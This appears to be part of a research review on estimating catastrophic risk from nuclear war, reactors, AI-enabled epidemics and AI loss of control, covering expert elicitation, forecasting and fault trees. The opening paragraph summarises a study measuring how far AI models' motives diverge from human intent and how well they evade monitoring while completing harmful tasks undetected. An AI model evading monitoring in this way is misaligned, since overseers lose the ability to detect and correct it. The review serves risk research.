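| Sienicki and Sienicki | Both | Pathways and barriers | Pathways |

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure the conditions for loss of control directly. It scores 13 AI models on how far their motives depart from what people intend, how much harm they can do, and how well they evade monitoring. It then multiplies the three scores, which is in effect an AND gate. The product correlated at 0.84 with how often the models completed a harmful task undetected in simulations. Like the scores for viruses, the product is not a probability.

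## Where do the probabilities come from when the event has never happened?

Most models of loss of control have no numbers because there are no events to count. The nuclear fault tree had the same problem at its last step, a leader's decision to launch. Analysts can use a formula for events that have never happened, obtain probabilities from specialists through a structured process called expert elicitation, or ask people with a good forecasting record. Recently, some have used language models as substitute experts. The answers can differ by a factor of ten or more. For a few inputs, researchers can run an experiment instead.

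### No launches after n warnings

Barrett and colleagues started with a uniform prior, which assumes that every probability of a launch is equally likely. From this they estimated the chance of a launch as 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of false warnings that did not lead to one.

The formula can be derived by placing points at random on a line from 0 to 1. The position of the first point is the unknown probability p. Each warning adds another point and leads to a launch if that point lands below p, which happens with probability p. If n warnings pass without a launch, all their points are above p, so p is the lowest of n + 1 points. The next warning leads to a launch if its point lands below p, which would make it the lowest of n + 2 points. A new random point is equally likely to take any of the n + 2 places in the order, so the chance of a launch is 1/(n + 2).

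Other priors give different answers. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, puts more weight on probabilities near 0 and 1. The sceptical prior in the table is a uniform prior updated on 98 earlier trials without an event.

| Prior | No trials | 1 trial | 37 trials | 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 33% | 2.6% | 0.10% |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 25% | 1.3% | 0.05% |
| Sceptical | 1% | 0.99% | 0.73% | 0.09% |

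After one trial without the event, the uniform prior gives a probability 34 times as high as the sceptical prior does, but after 1,000 such trials the two nearly agree. The Jeffreys prior's estimate stays at about half the uniform prior's however many trials pass without the event, so the choice of prior still matters somewhat even after a long record.

If Barrett and colleagues had used the sceptical prior for the decision to launch, their average risk of inadvertent war would have been roughly 0.05% a year instead of 2%. The Norwegian rocket incident is a single case, which is too little evidence to determine which prior is right.

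Splitting an event into more steps can also lower its estimated probability, even when the analyst has no data on any of the steps. The fault tree for nuclear terrorism includes the probabilities that an attack takes place in the United States or Russia, that it resembles an attack by the other state, and that staff pass the warning to the top level. Barrett and colleagues had no data on any of these, so they gave each a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. The product averages one in eight. If they had treated all three as a single unknown step, the average would have been one in two, four times as high.

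### The Lugar survey

The rate of nuclear terrorism in the same model came from a survey that US senator Richard Lugar published in 2005. Security specialists estimated the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The most common answer was 5%, and 79% of respondents thought that terrorists, rather than a government, would carry out the attack. Barrett and colleagues sampled the answers in proportion to how common they were, turned them into annual rates and multiplied by 0.79, so an answer of 5% became about 0.4% a year.

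They suspected that the answers were higher than the respondents' real beliefs, because the survey's apparent design encouraged two biases. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, and range equalising is the tendency to spread answers across all the options offered.

If a form lists 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 100%, somebody who believes the chance is 0.2% must choose between 0% and 5%, which is 25 times their estimate. The many higher options also make 20% look moderate. A form with the options 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% would probably draw lower answers from the same people, so neither form is neutral.

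No nuclear attack took place in the ten years after the survey, but this is weak evidence about who was right. A respondent who answered 5% gave a decade without an attack a 95% chance, and one who answered 50% gave it a 50% chance. The absence of an attack therefore favours the first answer by only 1.9 to 1.

### Panels and test questions

In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts first give their estimates and reasons separately. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts then revise their answers. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that three rounds typically take three to four months. A US assessment of five nuclear plants needed several hundred experts over several years.

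Murray and colleagues used a variant of this method for their model of ransomware attacks. For each input, the experts gave a best guess, a range and their confidence in that range. They then discussed the answers online, led by superforecasters, and gave a second set. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. A full set of answers for this one model required 50 estimates from each expert in each round.

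Even so, some answers were odd. One expert apparently overlooked the figure for attacks without AI and gave an estimate a third as large. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues also describe testing whether a reviewer would notice bad inputs. They sent twelve probabilities to a cybersecurity expert, having falsified three, and the expert objected to all three. That is encouraging, but it was only one expert, in a field with many past attacks to compare with. A reviewer of a nuclear war model would have much less evidence to use.

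Discussion tends to bring a panel's answers closer together, but agreement does not show that the answers are right. In an earlier study by Murray's team, two panels estimated how much AI systems of different abilities would help criminals develop malware. Lorenz and Fritz report that the two panels' averages differed by about 17 percentage points.

Roger Cooke's *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) describes a way to give better judges more influence. The analyst adds test questions from the same field whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. Experts get more weight if the true answers fall within their ranges about as often as they predicted, and if those ranges are narrow enough to be useful.

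Suppose two experts each give 90% ranges for ten test questions. The first expert's ranges contain the truth nine times and the second's only four times. If the second expert's ranges really were 90% ranges, a score that low would occur about once in 7,000 tests, so that expert's estimates get almost no weight. If the first expert then puts the chance of an accident at 2% and the second puts it at 20%, the weighted answer is close to 2%, while a simple average is 11%.

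Weighting the experts does not always change the result much. In a study of rising sea levels that used Cooke's method, the weighted median for 2050 under high warming was close to the unweighted one. For nuclear war or loss of control, the harder problem is finding suitable test questions, because an expert who is good at estimating false-alarm rates may not be good at estimating how a president would respond to a false alarm.

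### Specialists and skilled forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, with 169 specialists and superforecasters and 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Specialists forecasting in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. Both groups did much better than members of the public, but individually they did not beat a simple rule of predicting no change. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's.

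Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. Across four questions about it, specialists had given the actual outcome an average probability of about 25%, and superforecasters about 10%. One question was whether AI would achieve a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Specialists had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

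The two groups also disagree by roughly a factor of ten about the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival. The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and views on long-term risk, so short-term accuracy is little help in deciding which group to trust. The success of the no-change rule is another reason for caution, because the rule works well in quiet years but would never predict a catastrophe.

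In the institute's 2024 study of nuclear risk with Open Nuclear Network, the specialists' median was again higher than the superforecasters'. The Carnegie Endowment found no such pattern when it brought 36 specialists and forecasters together for three workshops in 2024. They considered hypothetical crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China, each of which began with 25 deaths. They then estimated the chance of each further step, given the one before:

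1. Another 100 people die.
2. The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert.
3. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region.
4. The United States uses one.
5. The adversary attacks a US state with nuclear weapons.

Participants' estimates of the chance that one crisis with China would reach the last step, an attack on a US state, differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once a second, one participant's figures implied a wait of about eleven seconds for an attack, and another's implied more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. The estimates were unrelated to the participants' areas of expertise.

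Multiplication accounts for part of this spread, since people who differ tenfold on each of the five steps differ 100,000-fold on the result. Participants could also add shortcuts, such as a crisis that goes straight from the first deaths to an attack on a US state, and leaving a shortcut out gave it a probability of zero. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 1% chance gets one in 10 billion, and adding a shortcut with a chance of one in a million would multiply that by about 10,000.

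Carnegie's researchers acknowledge that making the shortcuts optional may have biased the answers and that some participants struggled with conditional probabilities. They still think most of the uncertainty comes from real disagreement about how wars escalate. They are probably right, but the most extreme figures reflect the arithmetic more than what anyone believes.

### Finding the disagreement

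Splitting a risk into steps can at least show where people disagree. For every crisis in the Carnegie workshops, participants disagreed about the most likely route to an attack on a US state, naming at least five. But the three workshops largely agreed on which steps would be most useful to make less likely, mainly the last ones. Some of that agreement is to be expected, because most routes to the final outcome pass through those steps.

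Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) applied this idea to AI in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*. They used ASI-PATH, the fault tree for superintelligence, to compare the views of Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. They found that the two disagreed about whether people could evaluate an AI's values, whether people could give it good values, and whether it might develop good values by itself.

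A simplified example with invented figures shows how this helps. Two people give different probabilities for the tree's two conditions about safe goals, but agree there is a 20% chance that all the other conditions hold.

| | Human attempts to make the goals safe fail | The AI does not make its own goals safe | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 80% | 90% | 14.4% |
| Optimist | 40% | 10% | 0.8% |

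Their totals differ by a factor of 18. Human attempts account for a factor of two and the AI's own goals for a factor of nine, so evidence on whether AIs develop good values by themselves would narrow that gap most.

People can also agree on the overall probability but disagree about the steps that lead to it. If one person puts two steps at 10% and 50% and another puts them at 50% and 10%, both get 5% overall, but they would choose different safeguards. The Carnegie researchers therefore suggest that leaders ask their advisers which route to nuclear war they consider most likely, as well as how likely it is.

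### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The specialists' median was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect a model to match the virologists before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so in 2025.

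A conditional estimate can still be useful after a mistake like this, because readers can replace the wrong date and keep the rest. With the virology condition met, the specialists' figures would suggest a risk closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%. Yet when the institute later ran a survey about the risk in 2028, the median estimate was again 0.3%. The two surveys are not strictly comparable, since the later one had different participants and a broader definition of an outbreak, and the 1.5% assumed several abilities at once. Still, people may not revise their estimates as much as their earlier conditional forecasts imply.

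### A trial with 153 novices

The later survey accompanied an experiment on one of the inputs, how much AI helps a beginner. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the trial in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Over eight weeks, the nonprofit Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and language models from mid-2025. It removed the biosecurity safeguards from some of the models.

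Before the results were in, 77 people predicted what share of each group would complete the three most important tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest off, perhaps because specialists forget how hard their work is for a beginner. Parry and colleagues warn against generalizing from one noisy comparison.

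The results probably correspond to five successful novices in one group and four in the other. With so few successes, the trial would probably have missed a true doubling of the success rate. But it is strong evidence against the 27% success rate that the median forecaster expected with language models. The results apply only to the models of mid-2025, and developers have since released far more capable ones.

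Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results. Their median for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of them did not change their estimates. When the forecasters considered a future trial in which 25% of beginners succeed with AI and 5% without it, their median rose to 0.7%, so a fivefold increase in beginners' success roughly doubled the estimated risk. A trial can replace a guess about one step with a measurement, but experts still have to estimate how much that step affects the overall risk.

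Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks, but here they overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. A benchmark score alone is therefore a poor guide to this input.

### Language models as experts

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe considered human specialists the most valid source of estimates, but few people know both AI and a particular field of risk well. Language models are cheap and always available. For the ransomware model, Murray and colleagues had a language model answer under five expert profiles and compared its answers with those of the nine human experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

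Lorenz and Fritz tested panels of simulated experts on questions with known answers. They gave each panel the benchmark scores of several AI agents and asked it to predict another agent's score. Panels using GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about five percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for a simple average of the other agents' scores. But the simulated experts' ranges contained the right answer only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The task was also favourable because the panels had plenty of similar results to work from. On sea levels in 2050 under high warming, the panels' medians were about half those of human specialists.

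The profiles add less variety than a human panel would have, and five of them on one language model are closer to one expert answering five times than to five experts. Different profiles on the same model gave answers 2.4 percentage points apart, and this fell to 0.5 after they had seen a summary of each other's views. Answers from the same profile on different models were still 4.4 points apart.

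Simulated panels are easy to rerun, which makes it easier to find badly worded questions. In the ransomware study, the simulated panels estimated much lower ransoms than the human experts did. Their reasoning showed that most had started from $165,000, the average over all successful attacks, but the question was about the typical payment among victims who pay, which is $550,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, most of the gap disappeared.

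Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Their median answer in November 2026 was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The median among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question was 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

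If the 241 answers were independent and had no common bias, their average would be accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points. But language models learn from much of the same text, probably including published surveys of experts, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk therefore doubts that the answers are independent judgements, and warns that they may suggest a consensus that does not exist among people. An analyst who combined them with the researchers' answers might count some opinions twice.

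## How much risk lies in pathways nobody has listed?

Experts, forecasters and language models can give probabilities only for the pathways they are asked about. Completeness uncertainty is uncertainty about the pathways a model leaves out. Analysts omit some because they think them unimportant, as UK planners did with a coronavirus pandemic, and others because nobody has thought of them. In a Q&A on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts that listing thousands of accident sequences reduces this uncertainty but does not eliminate it.

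### Why a missing branch lowers the total

The output of an OR gate is at least as probable as any of its inputs, so omitting a route to disaster can never raise the estimated total. It lowers the total unless the other branches already cover every case in which the missing one would matter. Omitting a safeguard from an AND gate raises the estimate, because the model then leaves out the chance that the safeguard works.

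Overestimating the risk from listed pathways can hide the risk from unlisted ones. Suppose the listed pathways produce 4 accidents in 1,000 years and the unlisted ones produce 6. If analysts overestimate the listed pathways by a factor of 2.5, their model gives 10 accidents in 1,000 years, which is the correct total. They would then expect blocking every listed pathway to prevent all the accidents, but it would prevent only 40% of them.

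Something like this may have happened with reactors. The NRC notes that early studies used expert estimates of how often accident-starting events occur, and that these estimates were higher than later statistics. Early studies also paid little attention to fires and to accidents while a reactor is shut down or at low power. A French study later found that the risk during shutdown and low power could be comparable to the risk at full power.

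### The car that would not start

An experiment published in 1978 by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice missing branches in a fault tree. They showed college students a tree of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full tree had six named branches, with detailed causes under each, and a seventh called "all other problems". Two groups saw versions with three of the named branches removed. The researchers told all the students that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

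Each student divided 100 failed starts among the branches. The average answers are in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | Removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | Removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | Removed |
| Ignition | 14.4% | Removed | 34.3% |
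| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | Removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | Removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| Correct figure for "other" | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

Students who saw the full tree gave "other" 7.8%. Students who saw a pruned tree should have given it that 7.8% plus whatever the full-tree group gave the removed branches. For the first pruned tree, that meant a rise of 39 percentage points, but "other" rose by only 6. The students who saw this tree gave most of the missing share to the branches that remained.

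Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience also underestimated "other". Those who saw the first pruned tree assigned it 21.5%, but the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree implied that it should be 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students, which seems harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with 16% for students with the same tree. A later experiment, in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still did not adjust enough.

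The answers had to add up to 100, so this experiment could not show whether pruning a tree changes people's estimate of the total risk. In a follow-up, people who saw a pruned tree judged starting failures from all causes to be less likely. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations and found that a major one is availability, the tendency to judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind. An analyst who has spent months drawing a tree may be especially prone to this, because the listed causes are the familiar ones.

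### Reactors and their accident record

Reactor PRAs are among the few that can be compared with a long record of severe accidents. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counted eight commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel had melted. Three were at Fukushima in 2011, and the others include Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. By the end of 2012, the world's reactors had run for a combined 15,247 years.

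| Basis of the figure | Core damage once in |
|---|---|
| Makers' estimates for three newer designs | 1.4 to 10 million reactor-years |
| PRAs of 61 US reactors | 10,000 to 250,000 reactor-years (median about 20,000) |
| US record | 3,840 reactor-years (one accident) |
| World record | 1,900 reactor-years |

If the world's reactors had been as safe as the makers' least optimistic figure implies, the chance of even one such accident by 2012 would have been about 1%. None of the eight reactors was a newer design, so the makers could argue that the record does not apply to those designs. Raju finds that such low rates do not fit the record even if safety improved rapidly. To match the makers' figures, the new designs would have to be roughly 700 to 5,000 times safer than the average reactor so far.

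When the estimated risk is this low, a single omitted pathway can exceed the whole estimate. A pathway that damages a core once in 100,000 years would add only 3% to an estimate of once in 3,000 years, but it would be 20 times as large as an estimate of once in 2 million years.

The estimates for existing US reactors are harder to dismiss. The NRC objects that worldwide statistics treat all reactors as interchangeable, although designs, sites and regulations differ and estimates vary more than tenfold within the United States. The statistics also ignore improvements that operators made after accidents or to fix weaknesses found through a PRA. There have also been so few accidents that the result depends on which ones analysts count, and published estimates from the world record range from one accident in 500 reactor-years to one in 10,000.

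A rough test supports part of this defence. At the median US estimate of one core-damage accident in 20,000 reactor-years, the US had a 17% chance of at least one in its 3,840 reactor-years, so Three Mile Island does not show that the estimate is wrong. If reactors everywhere had that rate, the chance of six or more accidents in the world record, counting Fukushima as one, would be about 1 in 7,000. If we count only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, the chance of at least three is 4%. Either way, the average reactor worldwide has probably been more dangerous than the median US estimate. We cannot tell from this whether US analysts missed something or other countries' reactors were worse.

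According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, "we don't build our reactors that way" is a common response to an accident abroad. That may be true, but fixing the cause of one accident removes only a pathway that has already been found. Analysts developed detailed models of fires after a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. At Fukushima, a tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators. Raju calculates that if each generator independently had a 10% chance of failing in a year, the chance of losing 12 would be about 1 in 100 billion.

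The NRC considers the worldwide figures too coarse for regulation, but agrees that a large gap between them and the PRAs gives modellers good reason to re-examine their methods. In 1978, the official reviewers of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study were similarly "certain that the error bands are understated", as quoted by Slovic and colleagues, but could not tell by how much.

### Looking for missing branches

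One remedy is to search history. Baum and colleagues used past incidents and earlier studies to find their 14 routes to nuclear war. They thought these covered "perhaps the entire range" and designed the model so that others could add to it. A historical search finds causes that an analyst would not think of unaided, such as a research rocket that looks like a missile. But some of the routes it finds may no longer be possible, and it can miss ones that only become possible later. The only nuclear war so far began as a conventional war in which one side invented nuclear weapons, and Baum and colleagues point out that this cannot happen again.

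A structured hazard search, such as the PRA procedure for AI from Wisakanto's team, depends less on history because it starts from a standard list of an AI system's features rather than from well-known scenarios. According to Jackson and colleagues, assessors also ask how the features interact and whether any one of them is a bottleneck, without which harm could not occur. This should turn up combinations that nobody has discussed. However, the work grows quickly with the number of features, since 20 features form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The search also misses any danger that depends on a feature outside the list.

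Analysts can also divide a problem into categories that cover every case, as Baum and colleagues do when they divide nuclear wars by whether the attacker knows it is striking first. The list of causes within each category can still be incomplete, so analysts usually add a catch-all pathway, a branch labelled "everything else" that holds the probability of unlisted causes. Barrett and Baum's fault tree for superintelligence has several such branches.

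### When the analysis itself is wrong

A missing branch is one of several mistakes that can make a risk estimate too low. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a published probability of catastrophe is really a conditional probability, the chance of catastrophe given that the analysis is sound. The overall probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe given sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe given flawed) × P(flawed).

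In their example, a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Readers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possibility that the report is flawed adds one in a million to the total risk, while the possibility that it is sound adds just under one in a billion. The total is therefore about 1,000 times the report's figure, and a smaller figure in the report would barely change it. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of odds below 1 in 10⁴⁰ that a particle collider would create a disastrous black hole. With the same two guesses about errors, the total risk would still be one in a million.

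A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide the possible flaws into three groups:

- The theory may be inadequate. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it.
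- The model may leave something out. An American nuclear test in 1954 had a yield of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers had neglected a reaction that supplied most of the energy.
- The calculation may be wrong. Between 1% and 2% of the drug doses given in hospitals are incorrect, although the staff have every reason to get them right.

If an analysis has a 99% chance of an adequate theory, a 90% chance of an adequate model given that theory, and a 99% chance of correct arithmetic, it has an 88% chance of being sound.

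The correction matters most for tiny estimates. In the dispute over influenza research, Fouchier's figures gave at most 3 pandemics in 100 billion years from a laboratory with ten workers, while Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate for one laboratory was 1 pandemic in 10,000 years. A reader who is 99% sure of Fouchier's reasoning, and would otherwise accept the other side's lowest figure, should put the risk at about one in a million a year, which is over 30,000 times Fouchier's figure.

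For larger estimates, the effect is modest and can raise or lower the risk. The fault tree for inadvertent nuclear war gave an average risk of 2% a year. If there is a 30% chance that the tree is badly flawed, and the risk would be 0.2% a year in that case, the overall risk is about 1.5% a year.

Ord and colleagues admit that the probability of catastrophe given a flawed analysis is the hardest term to estimate. The conclusion of a flawed analysis can still be correct. They describe a safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven that put the risk from one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion a year. Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that part of the argument relied on the Earth's survival as evidence, but any observers would find that their planet had survived, however dangerous such collisions were. Their corrected limit for accelerators was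 even lower, at one in a trillion a year.

Some readers objected that the formula could be used to forbid anything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that with no known mechanism for catastrophe, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. That reply works for pencils but not for a new technology for which critics can describe a mechanism. The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. Even if there is a 90% chance that readers should take the original report at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate rises to about one in 10 million.

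A second, independent argument for safety reduces the problem. If three independent arguments each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. But if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they share a mistaken theory, the chance that all three fail is at least 1 in 1,000.

### How big should "everything else" be?

An analyst could estimate the risk from a catch-all pathway by subtracting the listed risk from the observed accident rate. The US record of one core-damage accident in 3,840 reactor-years, minus the median PRA estimate of one in 20,000, leaves about one in 4,800. The catch-all risk would be about four times that of all the listed pathways together. This figure is very rough, because it comes from a single accident and includes any errors in the estimates for the listed pathways. Across the NRC's 90% range for the US rate, the catch-all risk could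 be anywhere from zero to 15 times the listed risk.

Where there have been only near misses, a statistical formula called the Good–Turing estimate may help. It estimates the chance that the next event will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events. If 6 of 60 incidents were each the only one of its kind, there would be about a 10% chance that the next incident is of a new kind. The estimate depends on how finely the analyst sorts the incidents, and new kinds of incident may account for more or less than 10% of the risk.

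When there are no incidents to base an estimate on, modellers have to judge how much risk lies in unlisted pathways. The pruned-tree experiment suggests that their judgement will be too low, since the correct figures for "other" were two to three times what the participants gave. That factor will not carry over to other topics, because the experimenters had deliberately removed about 40% to 50% of the risk. A more direct check would be to ask specialists who have not seen the tree to list the ways the accident could happen. If a fifth of their answers have no place on the tree, a catch-all of 1% of the total is too small.

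An estimate of the unlisted risk can change a decision, even though it is a guess and nobody can install a safeguard against "everything else". Suppose, with invented figures, that the listed pathways carry a 1% risk. One safeguard would remove a listed pathway that contributes 0.4 percentage points. Another, such as emergency food stocks, would cut the risk from every cause, listed or not, by 30%.

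| Size of the catch-all | Specific safeguard removes | General safeguard removes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 points | 0.3 points |
| 0.33% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| 1% | 0.4 points | 0.6 points |

The choice depends only on whether the catch-all is above or below a third of a percentage point, which is much easier to judge than its exact size. Ord and colleagues reason backwards in the same way about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then running it is acceptable only if the chance of disaster given a flaw is below 0.15%. They did not think anyone had justified a figure that low.

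The objection is stronger when the choice is between two specific safeguards, because the catch-all adds the same amount to the risk under either. An analyst can also pick a catch-all to reach any total, but publishing it separately from the listed risk at least lets readers replace it with their own estimate.

### Is AI harder to cover?

Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder to list the ways AI can fail than to do so for reactors or aircraft, whose failures engineers can specify and bound, because general-purpose systems work in open-ended settings. Participants in their workshop thought that many current AI risk models may give only a lower bound on risk, since they include only a fraction of the possible scenarios, as SaferAI's models of cybercrime do. A lower bound is still useful for finding the largest known pathways or comparing safeguards, but not for establishing that a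 system is safe or that its risk is below a threshold.

The workshop also left open how many scenarios are enough, because no objective test exists. Loss of control has no equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attackers' methods that cybersecurity analysts share, and even in cybersecurity coverage is partial.

The many uses of AI systems may be less of an obstacle to fault-tree modelling than they first appear, because a fault tree starts from the outcome and there are far fewer kinds of catastrophe than uses. Many unlisted routes to catastrophe would also have to pass through the same few steps, such as an AI system acting for a long time without anyone noticing. A safeguard at one of those steps could work against causes that nobody has listed.

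Rapid change is probably the more serious difficulty. Suppose a list covers 90% of the risk when analysts draw it up, and each new generation of AI adds unlisted pathways equal to 20% of the original total risk. After four generations the list covers only half the risk, even if the original work had no mistakes. Reactors change too, but a design may run for decades, which gives analysts time to learn from its faults. Workshop participants worried that AI risk modelling has too few people and too little money to keep up.

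The last term in Sienicki and Sienicki's formula, P(E ∩ Cᶜ), is the probability of an existential outcome E without the specified catastrophe C. By definition, it includes every route to E without C, even those nobody has described. Unlisted ways of causing C belong in P(C) instead, so an analyst who calculates P(C) by adding up known pathways would need a catch-all term there as well.

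## Can a model of a recurring danger describe a one-time transition?

A fault tree could mislead readers about timing even if it lists every route to a disaster. The nuclear models assume that crises and false alarms arrive at a constant rate, which is rough but defensible for nuclear war. For a danger that comes with a single change, such as the first AI system that people cannot control, the same assumption can lead to the wrong advice even when the total probability is right.

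### Why Hellman used a constant rate

Hellman acknowledges that the risk of nuclear war has varied. He thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of the risk in the 66 years from 1955, but only 0.13% of the time. If so, that month was more than 80 times as dangerous as the average other month. But nobody knows when the next such month will come, so Hellman sees no basis for assigning more of the future risk to one year than to another.

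This defence works for the question he wanted to answer. James Schlesinger, a former US defence secretary, thought the country would have to rely on nuclear deterrence "more or less in perpetuity". Robert McNamara, another former defence secretary, thought doing so would destroy nations. Over such long periods, the total risk matters much more than its timing.

An average rate can still mislead when the true rate is uncertain. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% a year. The average rate of 1% would give a 39% chance of war over fifty years. But the two possible rates give chances of 5% and 61%, which average 33%.

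### Two ways to reach 39%

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk, which comes from being in a certain state, from step risk, which comes from moving into a new one. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids as an example of state risk. An asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is more time for it to happen. Step risk arises only when the step begins, and its size does not generally depend on how long the step takes.

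A stationary hazard is a danger whose annual rate stays roughly constant. At 1% a year, the probability that it occurs at least once in fifty years is 1 − exp(−0.5), or about 39%. A one-time transition carries risk only when it happens, and that risk could also be 39%. To compare the two, suppose that in year 50 the nuclear states disarm, which ends the first danger, and somebody makes the transition.

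| Change to the plan | Stationary hazard | One-time transition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 39% |
| Disarmament or the transition comes ten years later | 45% | 39% |
| A safeguard halves the danger, but only for the first ten years | 36% | 39% |
| A safeguard halves the danger, but only from year 25 | 31% | 20% |

A safeguard introduced late against a hazard whose yearly risk is constant still helps in every remaining year, but one meant for a one-time transition has to work when the transition happens, regardless of what it did in earlier years.

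Delay always adds to the risk from a stationary hazard. It does not raise the risk of the transition, and it lowers that risk only if people use the time. In July 2026 a group including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published a plan for slowing the race to superintelligence. Kokotajlo argued in Axios' *First look* (2026) that a delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems. If that work lowered the risk of the transition at a continuous rate of 5% a year, the risk would fall from 39% to about 24% in ten years.

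Years without a catastrophe are also evidence about the size of a recurring risk, but not about the risk of a transition that hasn't begun. Suppose we start with even odds that the recurring risk is a constant 1% or 0.2% a year. Fifty years without a catastrophe lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 40%. Now suppose we start with even odds that the transition carries a 39% or a 10% risk. Fifty years without a catastrophe before the transition leave those odds unchanged, because we would expect none in that period under either figure. Getting through the transition would lower the probability of the higher figure to 40%, but too late to inform decisions about that transition.

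Experiments on weaker AI systems during the years without a catastrophe could be better evidence, if those systems fail in the same ways as later ones.

### When the rate changes

Many dangers are neither constant nor confined to a single moment. For these, we add up the rate over time:

P(at least one event) = 1 − exp(−sum of the rate over time).

A rate of 0.5% a year for twenty years, then 3% for ten and 0.5% for another twenty, adds up to 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5, which again gives 39%. If the whole 0.5 fell within one week, it would represent a one-time transition. The formula handles all these cases, but very different dangers can have the same total.

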